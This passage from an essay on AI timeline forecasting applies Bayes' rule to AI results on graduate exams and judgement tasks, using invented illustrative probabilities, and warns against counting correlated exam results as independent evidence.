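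Another forecast that can soon be checked is Anthropic's official prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave this only about a 6% chance, but considered AI at least that capable more likely than not within ten years. If Anthropic's prediction is wrong, that would be a reason to trust its dates less, but little reason to doubt a forecast for the end of 2028.

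### How far exam results should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a piece of evidence justifies. The evidence matters only so far as it is more likely if one view is right than if the other is. Suppose that somebody gave short timelines a 30% chance before AI began to match graduates on exams, and thought that such exam parity by 2026 was 95% likely if short timelines were right and 60% likely if they were wrong. (All these numbers are invented.) After AI reached parity, the probability of a short timeline should be

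(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.285 / 0.705 ≈ 40%.

If exam parity was 90% likely even with a long timeline, the same calculation gives only 31%. Success on judgement tasks would be far stronger evidence, because someone with a long timeline would hardly expect it so soon:

| Evidence by late 2026 | Likelihood if the timeline is short | Likelihood if it is long | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
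| AI matches graduates on exams | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| AI matches graduates on exams, as nearly everyone expected | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| AI matches graduates on judgement tasks | 50% | 5% | 81% |
| AI does not match graduates on judgement tasks | 50% | 95% | 18% |

The choice between 40% and 31% depends on what scores people with long timelines expected, and the 2025 survey gives some idea of that. Forecasters with earlier dates tended to predict higher scores, for example on FrontierMath, so exam results favour short timelines a little. But forecasters with earlier and later dates were about equally accurate, so the answer is nearer 31%. Aschenbrenner himself had expected such scores and put little weight on them. Anyone who settled on 30% in 2026, when the exam results were already known, should not raise it because of them.

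The last row applies because AI had still not matched people on METR's judgement tasks in November, as Newsroom America reported. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

These failures may deserve less weight than the fall to 18% implies. A short timeline requires AI to do most graduate work by the end of 2028, so AI could reach parity on judgement tasks in 2027 or 2028 and still meet that deadline. Suppose parity by late 2026 was only 20% likely with a short timeline and 2% likely with a long one. Success would still have raised the probability of a short timeline from 30% to 81%, because it was ten times as likely with a short timeline. Failure lowers it only to 26%,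 since most people with short timelines would have expected failure at this stage too. The same failure in late 2028 would nearly rule out a short timeline.

The easiest mistake is to apply the rule again for every new exam. The results are not independent, because the general factor that Zhu found means a model that does well on one exam will probably do well on the rest, whichever timeline is right. Each exam with likelihoods of 95% and 60% multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.60, or 1.58. Someone who treated five of them as independent would multiply the odds by about 10 and go from 30% to 81%, as if AI had matched graduates on judgement tasks.

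We can avoid this by asking how likely each new result was, given the results already known. Once a model has passed the bar exam, a pass in medicine might be 98% likely with a short timeline and 97% likely with a long one, which would raise the probability of a short timeline from 40.4% to 40.7%. Sceptics have to follow the same rule. If models failed METR's and Epoch AI's tasks because of the same weakness in judgement, the second failure adds little evidence to the first.
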